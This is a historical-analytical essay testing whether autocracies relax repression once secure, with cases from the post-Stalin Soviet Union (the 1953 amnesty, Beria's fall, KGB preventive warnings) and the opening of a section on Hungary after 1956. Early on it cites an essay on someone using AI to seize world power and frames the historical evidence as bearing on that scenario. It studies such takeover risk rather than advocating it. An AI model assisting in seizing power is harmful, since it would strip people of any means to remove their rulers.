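# Autocracies that relaxed repression once their rule felt secure

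## The claim that secure rulers repress less, and how to test it

An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers in a free election. All autocracies rely to some degree on repression, which is a state's use of coercion against people under its rule to punish or prevent opposition or nonconformity. Repression ranges from killing and prison to censorship and warnings, and even seemingly similar regimes differ greatly in how much they use. In *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), Sheena Greitens puts deaths under Brazil's military junta at 18 a year and under Argentina's at 1,280.

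Repression also varies within one regime over time. Relaxation here means a lasting fall in repression while the same regime stays in power. The usual examples are the Soviet Union after Stalin, Hungary and East Germany under Soviet protection, Franco's Spain, China after Mao, Taiwan under the Chiang family and the Gulf monarchies. People cite these cases to support the claim that rulers repress mainly to keep power, so a ruler who felt safe would largely stop. The claim has recently been applied to artificial intelligence. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson suggests that someone who used AI to seize the world might behave better once their power was secure. Whether the historical cases support the claim depends on exactly what it predicts.

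### The instrumental view and its rivals

Niccolò Machiavelli gave an early version of this claim in *The Prince*. He wondered how Agathocles, the tyrant of Syracuse, could commit endless cruelties and still live for years among his citizens without a conspiracy against him. He answered that some rulers use cruelty well: they apply it "at one blow", because their security requires it, and then stop.

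Political scientists now express the same idea through models of how leaders decide. Christian Davenport's *State Repression and Political Order* (2007), a review of forty years of research, describes how scholars first treated repression as a kind of pathology of poor or closed political systems and later as a decision. In the later models, a leader weighs the benefits of coercion against its drawbacks, considers other ways of keeping control, and estimates the chance that coercion would work. Every statistical study Davenport reviewed found that challenges to the status quo increase repression, whatever the country, period or measure. He calls this pattern the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness".

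In the instrumental view, rulers repress mainly to keep power, so repression falls when the threat falls. In its strongest form, this view doesn't depend on the ruler's character. Police and informers cost money, arrests make enemies of the prisoners' families, and censors keep bad news from the ruler as well as from the public. Even a ruthless ruler who cares only about staying in power has no reason to continue once repression no longer makes him safer.

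If secure rulers repress less, repression should fall after the threat to their rule falls, and rise again when the threat returns. The second prediction is the harder test. Repression could decline over a long dictatorship for many other reasons, such as the ruler aging, the civil war receding or the country getting richer, but few of these trends would reverse in the same month that strikes break out.

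Davenport's law, that repression rises with dissent, supports the first prediction less than it seems to. It does not show how much repression would remain if there were no dissent, which is what matters for a perfectly safe ruler. Davenport (2015) later made a related point in *Licensing Repression*, arguing that the standard threat model is misleading because governments often repress when nobody has openly challenged them, or far more than the challenge would warrant.

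Defenders of the instrumental view can fairly reply that rulers respond to threats they expect, not only to protests that have already begun. But if any act of repression can count as a response to some future danger, no evidence could count against the view. Testing it therefore requires signs of threat that don't depend on the repression itself, such as strikes, guerrillas, plots within the military, hostile armies, or records of what leaders told one another in private.

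The word "secure" is also ambiguous. A ruler may be safe only because his police are everywhere, in which case dismantling the police would end his safety. Zhukov (2023) concludes that governments that defeat their challengers by force have to keep the policies that won them control, because an opportunistic challenger could arrive at any time. So the instrumental view predicts a deep relaxation only if the ruler would remain safe afterward. If his safety depends on the police, it predicts that killings will fall but the police state will remain.

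The most direct test of the view produced mixed results. In *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression*, Emily Ritter (2014) used event data for all states from 1990 to 2004 and analyzed whether governments repress separately from how harshly they do it. Leaders with more secure jobs were less likely to begin repressing, as the instrumental view predicts. But where repression did occur, greater job security was associated with more severe violations, so leaders who repress less often do not necessarily repress more gently. Ritter's sample also includes democracies, where job security means something rather different from what it means in a dictatorship like Franco's.

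In contrast to the instrumental view, rulers may repress for intrinsic reasons that remain when their power is safe, such as revenge, cruelty, ideology or the wish to remake society. If these motives drive repression, security alone should not reduce it.

Hannah Arendt made the most radical case for a motive of this kind in *Ideology and Terror*, a chapter of her *Origins of Totalitarianism*. She argued that totalitarian rulers believe they are carrying out a law of Nature or of History under which whole races or classes must disappear. Because it is a law of motion, it has no end point. When one condemned category is gone, the rulers must find another, so the killing would go on even if they ruled all of humanity. Arendt accepted that such regimes also use terror against opponents, and that they have to behave like ordinary tyrannies in their early stages. But she held that terror becomes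 total once it is "independent of all opposition". Her account therefore implies that the worst repression comes after the ruler is safe, which is a stronger claim than that repression doesn't fall.

Rulers with other intrinsic motives may stop repressing at other points, which complicates the test. A ruler bent on revenge may stop when his enemies are dead or abroad, and one who wants to collectivise the farms may stop when he has done so. From outside, both look like a ruler who relaxed because he felt safe. The second prediction helps tell them apart, since a ruler who had finished taking revenge would not start again merely because students were marching.

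### Secure against whom

"Secure" is also ambiguous in a second way, which matters more than the first. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik divides the politics of dictatorship into two conflicts. The problem of authoritarian control is the conflict between the rulers and the population they exclude from power. The problem of authoritarian power-sharing is the conflict between the dictator and the allies he needs to govern, such as party notables, generals and police chiefs.

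The second conflict removes far more dictators. Svolik collected all 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205, popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The count leaves out leaders who died naturally in office or left by an agreed procedure, so it does not measure how likely any given dictator was to fall.

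Regime security is high when the population or a foreign power is unlikely to overthrow the regime. Personal security is high when rivals inside the regime are unlikely to remove or kill the ruler. A ruler can have either without the other. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964, when the Soviet state faced no imminent threat of a popular uprising. Muammar Qaddafi had left nobody in his inner circle able to threaten him, but a popular uprising ended his rule.

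A ruler's personal insecurity often endangers ordinary people as well as rivals. *Tenure through Tyranny?*, a month-by-month study of leaders in 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006, found that leaders became vulnerable to coups when they answered a public challenge more weakly than observers would normally expect. A ruler with nervous generals therefore has a reason to repress protesters harshly even if the protesters could never topple him.

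Eelco van der Maat's *Genocidal Consolidation* (2020) extends the idea to mass killing. In roughly 40 percent of episodes of mass indiscriminate violence, governments killed people in areas they already controlled securely, as in Rwanda and Cambodia. Because these areas had no guerrillas to starve out, scholars had mostly attributed the killings to the leaders' ideology. Van der Maat points out that the timing doesn't fit this explanation. A fanatic who wants to survive should secure his power before he begins the killing, yet the killings tend to coincide with purges at the top, when leaders are least secure. He argues that leaders use the violence against rivals they are too weak to attack directly. An order to massacre an outgroup forces every local official to take part or refuse. Refusal exposes the rivals' supporters, while those who join in gain from the violence and become the leader's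 followers, and the leader purges his rivals later.

His argument leaves room for ideology. The same massacre can serve both a belief and a power struggle, and the 2020 article grants that ideology shapes what leaders see as a threat. The publisher's summary of van der Maat's 2024 book, *Elite Rivalry, Mass Killing and Genocide in Authoritarian Regimes*, goes further and calls mass killing "not ideological". If his argument is right, killing by a regime that faces no danger from its population doesn't by itself show an intrinsic motive, because the leader may still feel threatened by rivals within the elite.

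More personal security doesn't always mean less repression, either. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Carles Boix and Milan Svolik use a formal model to argue that a dictator shares power only while his allies can credibly threaten to rebel, and that he abandons councils and legislatures once the balance of power shifts far enough in his favor. Svolik's example of a ruler who completely escaped his allies' control is Stalin after the purges, when he could decide the fate of every Soviet official. A dictator's insecurity can therefore protect the people around him, and a regime might stop shooting its own ministers because its new leader is too weak to do it.

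Rulers also cannot easily protect themselves against both coups and popular unrest. Greitens argues that a dictator who fears a coup wants several rival security agencies recruited from narrow, trusted groups, while one who fears unrest wants a single agency drawn from all of society. The rival agencies compete in brutality and know little about the public, whereas the unified agency knows enough to watch people and single out a few of them early. A dictator who becomes less worried about his generals and more worried about unrest may therefore preside over fewer deaths and much more surveillance, even though his overall security has not changed.

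### Which repression fell

That possibility is why the kinds of repression should be considered separately. The four most important are killing, imprisonment, censorship, and preventive repression, which uses surveillance, warnings and restrictions to stop opposition before it forms.

Whether a regime appears to have relaxed repression can depend on what is counted, as an invented country of ten million people shows. In the regime's second year, its soldiers shoot 3,000 opponents, the courts jail 20,000, and the police, who have few files and even fewer informers, summon perhaps 1,000 people for a warning. Twenty years later, the soldiers shoot nobody and the prisons hold 300 political prisoners, but the police have an informer in every factory and summon 60,000 people a year. Most go home the same afternoon and skip the meeting they had planned to attend. Someone counting deaths would call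 this one of the great relaxations of the century, while someone counting the people the state had frightened out of politics might say that repression had grown.

Real regimes make trades of this sort in more than one direction. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014) found that dictators who rely on parties and a legislature for co-optation (buying support or silence with jobs, money, status or a share in decisions) censor less but torture and imprison more. Zhukov describes the opposite trade, in which coercion becomes less lethal and the population less free. In his review, Davenport calls the wider error "confusing replacement with reduction". He meant cases where a government turns from coercion to persuasion or material rewards, but the phrase also fits a swap between two kinds of coercion.

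The evidence tends to make relaxations look bigger than they were, because executions and prison terms leave records and witnesses, while a private warning from an officer may leave neither. Greitens notes that studies of repression tend to begin with public protest, so they begin with cases where the police have already failed to prevent it.

### Four questions for each case

1. What fell, and by how much? The answer has to name the kind of repression and give a number or at least a rate. It also needs a sensible starting point. Almost any year looks mild beside the massacre that followed a civil war, so a fall from the peak says less than a fall from the regime's ordinary level.

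2. Did security come first? If the releases began while the regime was still in danger, security can't explain them. Causation may also run backwards, because an amnesty can win over former enemies and make the ruler safer. And what counts is the security the ruler believed he had. Frightened subjects hide their opinions, so a dictator may be quite safe and have no way of knowing it.

3. Did repression return with threat? A quick return is the best evidence that the ruler had been treating repression as a tool all along. It is also bad news about the relaxation, since it shows that the tool was still in the drawer. If no serious threat ever came back, the question has no answer for that case, and the long calm is weaker evidence than it looks.

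4. What else changed at the same time? A new ruler may have brought different aims, or a need to distance himself from the last one. Repression may have become too expensive, foreign governments may have pressed for releases, or the police may have found a cheaper substitute such as surveillance.

A relaxation that follows a change of ruler is especially doubtful evidence that security reduces repression. In *Democracy Is the Antidote to State Repression*, an interview about their study of 250 spells of severe repression between 1976 and 2006, Davenport and Appel (2022) describe repression as a "juggernaut". The few people who order it may weigh its advantages and drawbacks at first, but they then stop listening to anyone outside their group, and the policy continues. Their book, *The Death and Life of State Repression*, concludes that change is rare unless something disturbs the ruling group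 itself, and that democratisation does so most effectively. On this account, repression can continue for years after the threat has ended because no one is in a position to stop it, even if no one involved is cruel or fanatical. A relaxation that came only after a dictator's death fits this account at least as well as the instrumental view, and only the order of events and the leaders' own records can show which is right.

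Answers to the four questions cannot show how often security leads to relaxation, or how likely the next secure ruler is to relax. People collected these cases because the regimes relaxed, so they leave out rulers who became secure and repressed as much as before or more. Greitens compares Taiwan and Chile, where violence was high in the early years and then dropped, with the Philippines, where it escalated over the course of the dictatorship. A list of relaxations would include Taiwan and Chile but omit the Philippines. The cases can still establish that an autocracy can relax repression and remain an autocracy, and they may show why a particular regime did so.

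## The Soviet Union after Stalin, 1953 to 1964

When Joseph Stalin died on 5 March 1953, the Soviet Union held about 2.5 million people in the Gulag, its system of labour camps and colonies. Close to three million more lived in exile in remote parts of the country, many of them from ethnic groups that Stalin had deported wholesale. *De-Stalinising Eastern Europe* (Stibbe and McDermott, 2015) reports that by 1960 only 550,882 prisoners remained in the camps, and the state was lifting the last restrictions on most of the exiles.

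The Communist Party kept its monopoly of power throughout, so the Soviet case counts as a relaxation in the strict sense. But it fits poorly with the view that rulers relax repression when they feel secure, because the relaxation began three weeks after Stalin's death, when his heirs were in danger from one another.

### The amnesty of March 1953

Lavrentii Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police and now headed the newly merged police ministry, the MVD, was responsible for the amnesty. On 26 March he sent the Presidium, the party's top leadership body, a memorandum reporting that there were 2,526,402 prisoners. Of these, 590,000 were serving five years or less for minor offences, 438,000 were women, 238,000 were over fifty and 198,000 were seriously ill. He classed fewer than one in ten of all prisoners as dangerous to the state. He argued that the rest posed no serious threat and that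 long imprisonment often broke up their families.

The Presidium approved the decree the next day. It freed people with sentences of up to five years, people convicted of economic crimes and some military crimes, pregnant women, mothers of young children, minors, the old and the incurably ill. It also halved the terms of many who remained imprisoned.

Historians disagree about how many prisoners the decree released. *The "Cold Summer of 1953" in Kirov Region* (Yungblyud and Mashkovtsev, 2020) reports that it covered 1,203,000 prisoners and that 1,032,000 of them had left by 1 August. Aleksei Tikhonov's *The End of the Gulag* puts the releases at some 1.5 million within three months, and James von Geldern's *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG* puts them at more than 1.5 million. The most likely reason for the gap is that the decree also closed criminal cases against another 404,000 people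 still under investigation. Including them brings the total to 1.6 million, but they were not released from camps. The Gulag counted 45 percent fewer prisoners in June 1954 than in January 1953, which fits the lower figure better.

According to Tikhonov's breakdown, about 61 percent of the prisoners released under the 1953 amnesty had stolen state, public or personal property, and some of them had taken bread during the famine of 1946 and 1947. The decree excluded anyone serving more than five years for "counter-revolutionary" crimes, which ruled out most political prisoners. The amnesty therefore reduced political repression by much less than a million releases would suggest.

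### The fall of Beria

Besides the amnesty, Beria had investigators reopen the Doctors' Plot, a fabricated case against Kremlin physicians, and on 4 April he banned torture. He proposed lifting the limits on where citizens could live and curbing the Special Board, a panel inside the police ministry that sentenced people without a trial. He also sent his colleagues ministry figures showing that the state had arrested, killed or exiled 270,000 people in Lithuania, a tenth of the population, between 1944 and 1952.

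On 26 June, army officers waiting in the next room walked into a Presidium meeting and arrested Beria. The other leaders replaced the chief prosecutor with a more obedient one and set up a special court, whose judges included a general who had helped make the arrest. Beria was dead by the end of the year.

Joseph Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, a history of succession struggles, argues that Beria's colleagues removed him mainly because they feared his control of the secret police and its files. They had no serious quarrel with his policies and continued several of them, so Torigian does not see his fall as a defeat for reform. The popularity of his reforms did count against him, because it might have made him too strong. Notes for Georgii Malenkov's speech at the arrest include the complaint that "comrades are unsure of who is listening to whom", and the defence minister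 later told the party's Central Committee that recordings of five leaders' conversations had been seized. Beria denied ordering any eavesdropping, and Torigian finds no reliable evidence that he was planning a coup. But his colleagues could not rely on party rules to protect them if he chose to use the police and its files against them.

After removing Beria, Stalin's successors weakened the police in several steps, which Yoram Gorlizki describes in *Policing post-Stalin society* (2003). On 1 September 1953 they abolished the Special Board. In March 1954 they moved state security from the police ministry to a new Committee for State Security, the KGB. Lazar Kaganovich, one of the old guard, told his colleagues that a committee would answer to the party more closely than a ministry did. Over two years the leadership dismissed 4,000 compromised managers from the police ministry and filled many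 of their posts with party officials. It also cut the ministry's internal troops by 40,000, leaving about 18,000 by November 1956. The leadership would probably not have cut these troops by more than two-thirds if it had mainly feared its own population.

### Camp revolts, the 1956 speech and the releases

Political prisoners left out of the amnesty soon revolted. Prisoners went on strike in late May 1953 at Norilsk, in the far north, and in July at Vorkuta, a coal-mining complex west of the Urals. Another major revolt followed in 1954 at Steplag, a camp complex in Kazakhstan, where the authorities sent in tanks after forty days. The leadership, which had moved the Gulag to the Ministry of Justice in March 1953, returned the camps to the police ministry after the strikes and began to wind them down.

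At first the state released few political prisoners. In May 1954 the party set up a commission to examine how interrogators had forced confessions, and several thousand political prisoners went free as a result. Many had to live in exile in remote regions.

The pace changed after 25 February 1956, when Nikita Khrushchev, by then the party's leader, gave a closed speech to its Twentieth Congress. He told the delegates that Stalin was personally responsible for mass terror against loyal communists, and that the party could not hide these violations of legality. People in the hall already knew much of this, but the party had never admitted the scale of the terror or blamed Stalin for it. The speech spread through party meetings at home and appeared in full in the West by June.

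That same year Khrushchev sent the camps review commissions that could free prisoners on the spot. Marc Elie (2007), in *Impossible Rehabilitation*, finds that they released a great many prisoners but rehabilitated very few. Rehabilitation meant that the state withdrew the conviction. Commission members could not agree on what to do about people convicted of "nationalism" or "treason" during the Second World War, who by then made up most of the political prisoners.

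By Stibbe and McDermott's count, courts rehabilitated up to 800,000 Soviet citizens, some of them long dead, between 1954 and 1961. But by 1960 only about a third of former political prisoners had managed to get a court to re-examine their cases. The others still had convictions that the state had forgiven but not declared wrongful.

The 550,882 prisoners of 1960 included convicts of every kind. An exact number of political prisoners for that year is harder to find, but new convictions suggest the scale. Courts convicted 3,380 people of anti-Soviet agitation in 1957 and 1958, and the KGB's cases for all state crimes led to 5,413 punishments over the next four years. Even with the wartime cases added, the total was probably in the thousands or low tens of thousands. Official figures also miss some dissidents. According to KGB Documents, an online collection of Lithuanian secret police records,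 officials began charging dissidents with theft or embezzlement because Khrushchev had declared that the country had no political prisoners.

### Why the leaders relaxed repression

Stalin's last years do not fit easily with the view that rulers relax repression once they are secure. By 1952 no colleague could threaten him, he had the atomic bomb, and his police had largely crushed the nationalist guerrillas on the western border. Yet he kept 2.5 million people in the camps. That October he attacked his old comrades Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan in front of the Central Committee, and Torigian reports that historians agree he meant to liquidate the older leaders. A defender of the instrumental view can reply that Stalin did not feel safe, and Molotov remembered him as suspicious and trusting nobody at the end. But if Stalin could not feel safe even then, a ruler's actual security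 is a poor predictor of whether he will relax repression.

After Stalin died in March 1953, the regime was about as secure against its population as it had been in February, but its leaders were much less sure of one another. The order of events therefore rules out the simplest version of the claim, in which a ruler becomes secure and then releases prisoners, but several other explanations remain possible.

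One explanation for the relaxation is that the camps cost too much, and police ministry officials were already proposing to move prisoners out of them while Stalin was alive. In 1949 officials drafted a plan to release the prisoners of one northern coal basin from the camps after five years and settle them nearby as exiles, with houses and families. In 1951 Stepan Mamulov, a deputy minister close to Beria, wanted to do the same with 1.8 million prisoners, most of the Gulag's population. He expected this to save the state 8 billion rubles a year in upkeep. The head of the Gulag objected that the change would disrupt projects that depended on camp labour, and the ministry rejected the plan.

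Tikhonov compares Mamulov's list with the amnesty two years later and finds almost the same mix of offences. Theft of public property made up 35 percent of the first and 33 percent of the second. He concludes that the amnesty came mainly from the ministry's wish to be rid of camps that cost more than they produced, and that Stalin's death only provided the opportunity. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two lists that cover well over half of the same prison population will resemble each other. The ministry also had not worked out how to carry out a release on this scale. *The Amnesty of 1953* (Vorobyova 2021) describes a rushed operation in which the Gulag's managers had to improvise as problems came up.

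Still, the plans show that senior policemen thought the camps were too big while Stalin was alive. *POWs and Purge Victims*, a study of how the party treated returning members, cites the historians Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk for the view that Beria and Malenkov knew the Gulag needed changing but could do nothing because Stalin opposed change. Waste explains what his successors did once he was gone, but it can't alone explain why the change came in 1953, because the camps had been wasteful for years.

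Cost also does not explain how far the change went. Prisoners made up no more than a tenth of industrial workers even at the peak, by the economist Paul Gregory's estimate, but they mattered much more in the far north and east, where free workers were reluctant to go. In *Khrushchev's Gulag*, Elie finds that giant camps in remote regions survived until at least 1964, that they still had to cover their costs with convict labour, and that economic officials were reluctant to lose workers they could send anywhere. If the leaders had cut forced labour only because it was uneconomic, they would have given up more of it.

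Stalin's heirs also relaxed repression partly because they feared one another. They had all lived under a police force that could arrest any of them, and several had only just escaped his last purge. The Special Board, the torture of suspects and the secret files threatened Presidium members much as they threatened ordinary people. The leaders dismantled these things to protect themselves, and ordinary people benefited as well. The protection lasted, and Beria was the last major Soviet politician whom his colleagues put to death. When Khrushchev defeated Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich in 1957, he gave them minor jobs, and when his own colleagues removed him in 1964, they let him retire.

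Stalin's heirs relaxed repression because they were insecure and the repressive apparatus itself threatened them. This is the opposite of rulers relaxing repression once they feel secure. It also fits Boix and Svolik's argument that a dictator's weakness can protect the people around him, since none of the heirs was strong enough to rule as Stalin had.

But self-protection cannot explain the amnesty, because Beria, who proposed it, controlled the police, and his colleagues did not remove him until three months later. Rivalry may also have contributed. Yungblyud and Mashkovtsev note that some Russian historians see the amnesty as a bid for popularity by Beria, who badly needed a new reputation. Others point to disorder in the camps, where gangs of prisoners were killing each other and officials were losing control well before Stalin died.

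The great strikes did not cause the amnesty, since the first began two months after it, but they probably hastened the reductions that followed. Gulag History's online exhibition *Dissidents* holds that the uprisings contributed to the decision to shrink the camp system further, and Andrea Graziosi's *The great strikes of 1953 on Soviet labor camps* calls them both a cause and a symptom of the system's decline. The authorities broke the strikes by force, then closed many of the camps over the next few years. In the simple instrumental view, a rising threat should bring more repression, which explains the force but not the releases. A shrewder instrumental ruler, however, would see that holding tens of thousands of angry political prisoners together had created the threat.

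That leaves the possibility that some of the leaders thought the terror was wrong. Jeffrey Hardy, in *The Gulag after Stalin*, argues that the penal reform of the 1950s was a serious attempt to turn the camps into humane institutions that would re-educate criminals. Nikolai Dudorov led the reform. Khrushchev brought him in from the party apparatus in 1956 because he had never worked in the security services.

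Khrushchev's motives are harder to judge. He had organised mass repression himself as the party's chief in Ukraine, and blaming Stalin and Beria drew attention away from that. The 1956 speech also hurt Molotov and Kaganovich, who had been closer to Stalin for longer. But Khrushchev kept criticising Stalin's rule after he had defeated them. He had Stalin's body removed from the mausoleum on Red Square in 1961, and in 1962 he personally approved the publication of Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, a novella set in a labour camp. He would have had less reason to do this if he had only wanted to use Stalin's victims against his rivals.

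No single motive explains all the Soviet reforms of this decade, and none of those discussed here happened because a ruler had become more secure. The cost of the camps and the disorder in them best explain why Beria wanted to free so many petty offenders so quickly. The leaders' fear of each other best explains why they broke the power of the secret police, the change that made another mass terror unlikely. The camp revolts added urgency, and both conviction and rivalry lay behind the 1956 speech and the release of political prisoners.

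### Repression rises again

The Soviet case offers a test of whether repression returned when the leadership felt threatened. The Hungarian rising of autumn 1956 frightened Soviet leaders, partly because it followed so closely on Khrushchev's speech. According to figures compiled by the historian Vladimir Kozlov, there were 1,964 Soviet convictions for anti-Soviet agitation in 1957 and 1,416 in 1958. In Latvia, Keruss (2016) finds that the KGB opened 20 cases of this kind in 1956 and 62 in 1957.

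Few of the people put on trial were conspirators. KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group that keeps an archive of Soviet dissent, describes people sent to the camps for five or eight years for "loose talk". Some had said, often while drunk, that communists should be hanged as they had been in Hungary. Once the alarm had passed, the authorities released many of these prisoners in 1959 and 1960, and convictions fell to 1,072 for 1961 to 1965, a little over 200 a year.

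The rise and the fall are the best evidence for the instrumental view in this case, but the rise was small compared with repression under Stalin. In his last years the secret police secured tens of thousands of political convictions a year. When Khrushchev's regime was most alarmed, there were fewer than 2,000 in a year, and nobody reopened the mass camps or brought back the Special Board. Threat explains why repression rose and fell around its new level, but the drop to that level came from the change of rulers and what they did to the police.

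Nine years into the relaxation, the leaders were still willing to use lethal force against street protest. In June 1962 workers at a locomotive factory in Novocherkassk, in southern Russia, went on strike after the government raised the price of meat and butter while the factory was cutting their pay. Soldiers fired into a crowd in the city centre and killed about two dozen people. Courts then condemned seven supposed ringleaders to death and sent many others to the camps, and the government kept the killings secret for a generation.

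Khrushchev's campaign against religion fits the instrumental view less well. Between 1958 and 1964 the state closed thousands of Orthodox churches and five of the church's eight seminaries, and it pressed parents not to take children to services. One could call this a security measure in Lithuania, where the Catholic Church had ties to national resistance, but in most of Russia the clergy were loyal and the congregations elderly. The campaign also began just after Khrushchev had defeated his rivals, when he was at his most secure. His motive was intrinsic, since he was promising to build a communist society within a generation and religion had no place in it. His successors, who did not share his enthusiasm, let the campaign lapse.

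### Profilaktika: warnings in place of prison

As the number of prisoners fell, the KGB turned to a method of preventive repression it called *profilaktika*, a medical term for preventing disease. Genrikh Yagoda, the head of the secret police, had already said in 1934 that he wanted to prevent crimes. His officers lacked the information to do that person by person, and under Stalin prevention came to mean jailing or killing anyone who might become an enemy.

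The practice of issuing warnings developed partly because the state was releasing prisoners and deportees. Mark Harrison (2015), in *If You Do Not Change Your Behaviour*, traces it through KGB files from Lithuania, since the central files in Moscow remain closed. After the war, the police in Lithuania warned Catholic priests whom they had decided not to imprison, and later guerrillas coming out of the forests. In the mid-1950s, tens of thousands of prisoners and deportees came home from Siberia, and the police warned many of them too. Harrison supposes, without direct proof, that someone in Moscow then realized that a method that worked on dangerous people would also work on the far larger number who were merely careless.

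*If You Do Not Change Your Behavior* (Nazrullaeva and Harrison 2023) dates the KGB's general adoption of preventive warnings to 1958 and 1959. In June 1958 the Supreme Court reviewed the recent wave of political cases and found that too many lacked evidence of counter-revolutionary intent. In December Aleksandr Shelepin, who favoured a milder policy than Ivan Serov, replaced him as head of the KGB. A few weeks later Khrushchev told a party congress that prevention would be central to the civic education of the young.

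The process began when the KGB learned from an informer, a tapped telephone or an opened letter that someone had said or done something out of line. This might be a subversive joke, a drunken speech in praise of capitalism, a leaflet, an illegal flag, too much interest in military matters, or an unauthorised friendship with a foreign sailor. Because informers were scarce, the KGB placed them where bright young people studied and worked.

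Officers then moved towards prosecuting repeat offenders and anyone they judged to have acted out of hostility to the Soviet order. If a first offender still professed loyalty, the KGB treated him as "politically immature" or confused, and therefore correctable. In Lithuania, most of the people it chose for correction were young Lithuanian men in ordinary jobs.

Next the KGB invited the person in for a talk. An officer asked why the person had behaved this way and explained where such behaviour could lead. He used no violence and did not conduct the talk as an interrogation. Both sides spoke, but the only acceptable ending was for the person to admit a mistake and pledge to correct it. Sometimes the KGB staged the talk in front of colleagues or fellow students, who joined in the criticism.

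The pledge was useful because a threat backed it. A 1970 report from the port of Klaipėda records that an officer told one woman to expect "more severe measures of influence" if she repeated her remarks. He did not need to be specific, because the KGB had influence over courts, employers, landlords, teachers and doctors, and could damage the lives of a person and their family without arresting anyone. Some people lost their university places at once. The KGB kept the others under surveillance for months or years, and they had to assume it was doing so.

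In October 1975 Yurii Andropov, the head of the KGB, gave the party leadership a secret report, *About Some Results of Preventive-Prophylactic Work of the State Security Organs*. Its figures cover everyone the courts punished in KGB cases and, from 1967, everyone the KGB warned.

| | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 | 1971–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People punished, all state crimes | 5,413 | 3,251 | 2,456 | 2,423 |
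| for treason | 1,010 | 457 | 423 | 350 |
| for anti-Soviet agitation | 1,601 | 502 | 381 | 348 |
| for smuggling | 47 | 103 | 183 | 474 |
| People warned | no central count | no central count | 58,298 | 63,108 |
| Warned people later punished | no central count | no central count | 100 | 50 |

The total understates how far political prosecutions fell, because smuggling cases rose tenfold. Excluding smuggling and currency offences, the number of people punished fell by about two-thirds between the first period and the last. Meanwhile the KGB warned some 121,000 people in eight years, or about 15,000 a year. It warned 25 people for every one punished, and for anti-Soviet agitation the ratio was 96 to one. Only 150 of the people warned were later punished.

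Andropov credited the decline mainly to prevention, but his table does not prove it. Nearly three-quarters of the fall in punishments came between the first period and the second, before anyone was counting warnings centrally. After 1967, when the KGB did count them, punishments hardly changed. The tiny number of repeat offenders is also weak evidence, because the KGB picked people who had offended once and still claimed to be loyal, and most of them might never have committed a state crime even without a warning. The figures do show that by the 1970s a Soviet citizen who attracted the KGB's attention was far more likely to be warned than tried.

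Harrison calls this method a complete contrast to Stalin's time, because the earlier police had removed suspect people from society and the later police tried to keep them in it. Edward Cohn (2017), in *Coercion, Reeducation, and the Prophylactic Chat*, warns against treating it as straightforward liberalisation. In his account, the method combined the old tools of coercion and surveillance with an ideological project of moral reform, and it suited working policemen so well that they kept using it after the enthusiasm of the Khrushchev years had faded.

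The two accounts differ mainly in what they compare. A frightening afternoon in a KGB office was far better than ten years in a camp. But KGB officers could also reach people whom no court would have convicted, and Nazrullaeva and Harrison find that they increasingly did. In the late 1950s the Lithuanian KGB concentrated on people with a suspect past, such as links to the guerrillas. By the 1970s a larger share of its targets had no such past on record, and the KGB blamed their behaviour on foreign influence. The original danger, armed resistance, had ended two decades earlier, but surveillance had spread to new people instead of shrinking.

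A disturbance in the Lithuanian city of Kaunas in 1972 shows how the method could work. A young man's public suicide set off two days of demonstrations, which Harrison estimates drew 3,000 to 3,500 people, about one in twelve of the city's young adults. The police beat many of them and detained 400 on the first day, but shot nobody. Only 40 people were formally punished, and the KGB dealt with the aftermath largely by issuing more warnings. In Novocherkassk ten years earlier, the state had shot protesters and sentenced others to death. The crowds and officials were different in the two cases, but by 1972 the police also knew enough about individuals to intimidate them separately.

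That knowledge also helped keep the regime safe. Warnings stayed at 15,000 to 16,000 a year until 1985, then fell to a few hundred by 1989 as Mikhail Gorbachev loosened controls of every kind. Lithuania declared its independence in March 1990. Gorbachev had also permitted competitive elections and a much freer press, so nobody can say how much the drop in warnings mattered. But the calm of the 1970s had depended at least partly on the police, and a leader would have been wrong to take it as proof that he no longer needed them.

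## Hungary and East Germany under a Soviet guarantee

Unlike the Soviet leaders who succeeded Stalin, the communist rulers of Hungary and East Germany had a foreign protector. The Soviet army put down a rising across East Germany in June 1953 and crushed a revolution in Hungary in November 1956. From then on, both the rulers and the people of these countries had good reason to expect that Soviet tanks would come back if there was another rebellion.

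An outside guarantor is a foreign power whose forces keep a regime in place whatever its population wants. Such a guarantee is the nearest historical parallel to security that doesn't rest on consent. A ruler backed by a foreign army can, at least in principle, do without much of his own police, so on the instrumental view Hungary and East Germany should have relaxed repression early and substantially.

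The Soviet guarantee protected the regime but not its leader. Soviet leaders pushed out Hungary's Stalinist chief, Mátyás Rákosi, in the summer of 1956, and Walter Ulbricht lost the leadership of East Germany in 1971 after Leonid Brezhnev backed Erich Honecker. Soviet tanks also could not make people work hard or stop them from leaving the country, which mattered a great deal in East Germany.

### Hungary: reprisals after the danger had passed

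On 4 November 1956, as Soviet troops attacked Budapest, János Kádár announced a new government and promised that nobody would suffer for taking part in the revolution. The armed resistance held out for about a week. Workers' councils then kept resisting through strikes, and they had far more popular support than Kádár.

By early December the party had raised a paramilitary force of about 10,000 men, which fired on demonstrators in several towns with Soviet help. The worst shooting, at Salgótarján on 8 December, killed between 50 and 130 people, according to *Reprisals in Hungary, 1956*, an article in the Hungarian history magazine Rubicon. The government then outlawed the workers' councils and declared martial law. Over the next year its summary courts tried 513 people and sentenced 70 of them to death.

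Until the first weeks of 1957 the regime was fighting real opposition, much as the instrumental view would predict. The larger wave of repression came afterwards. *The Crimes of the Communist Regime in Hungary* (2010), a national report for a conference in Prague, dates the mass reprisals to a time when "hardly a sign of resistance remained". In March 1957 Kádár agreed with the Soviet leaders to speed up the trials, and new people's courts followed in April. The police had been arresting people for resisting after the invasion, but now began to arrest people for their part in the revolution.

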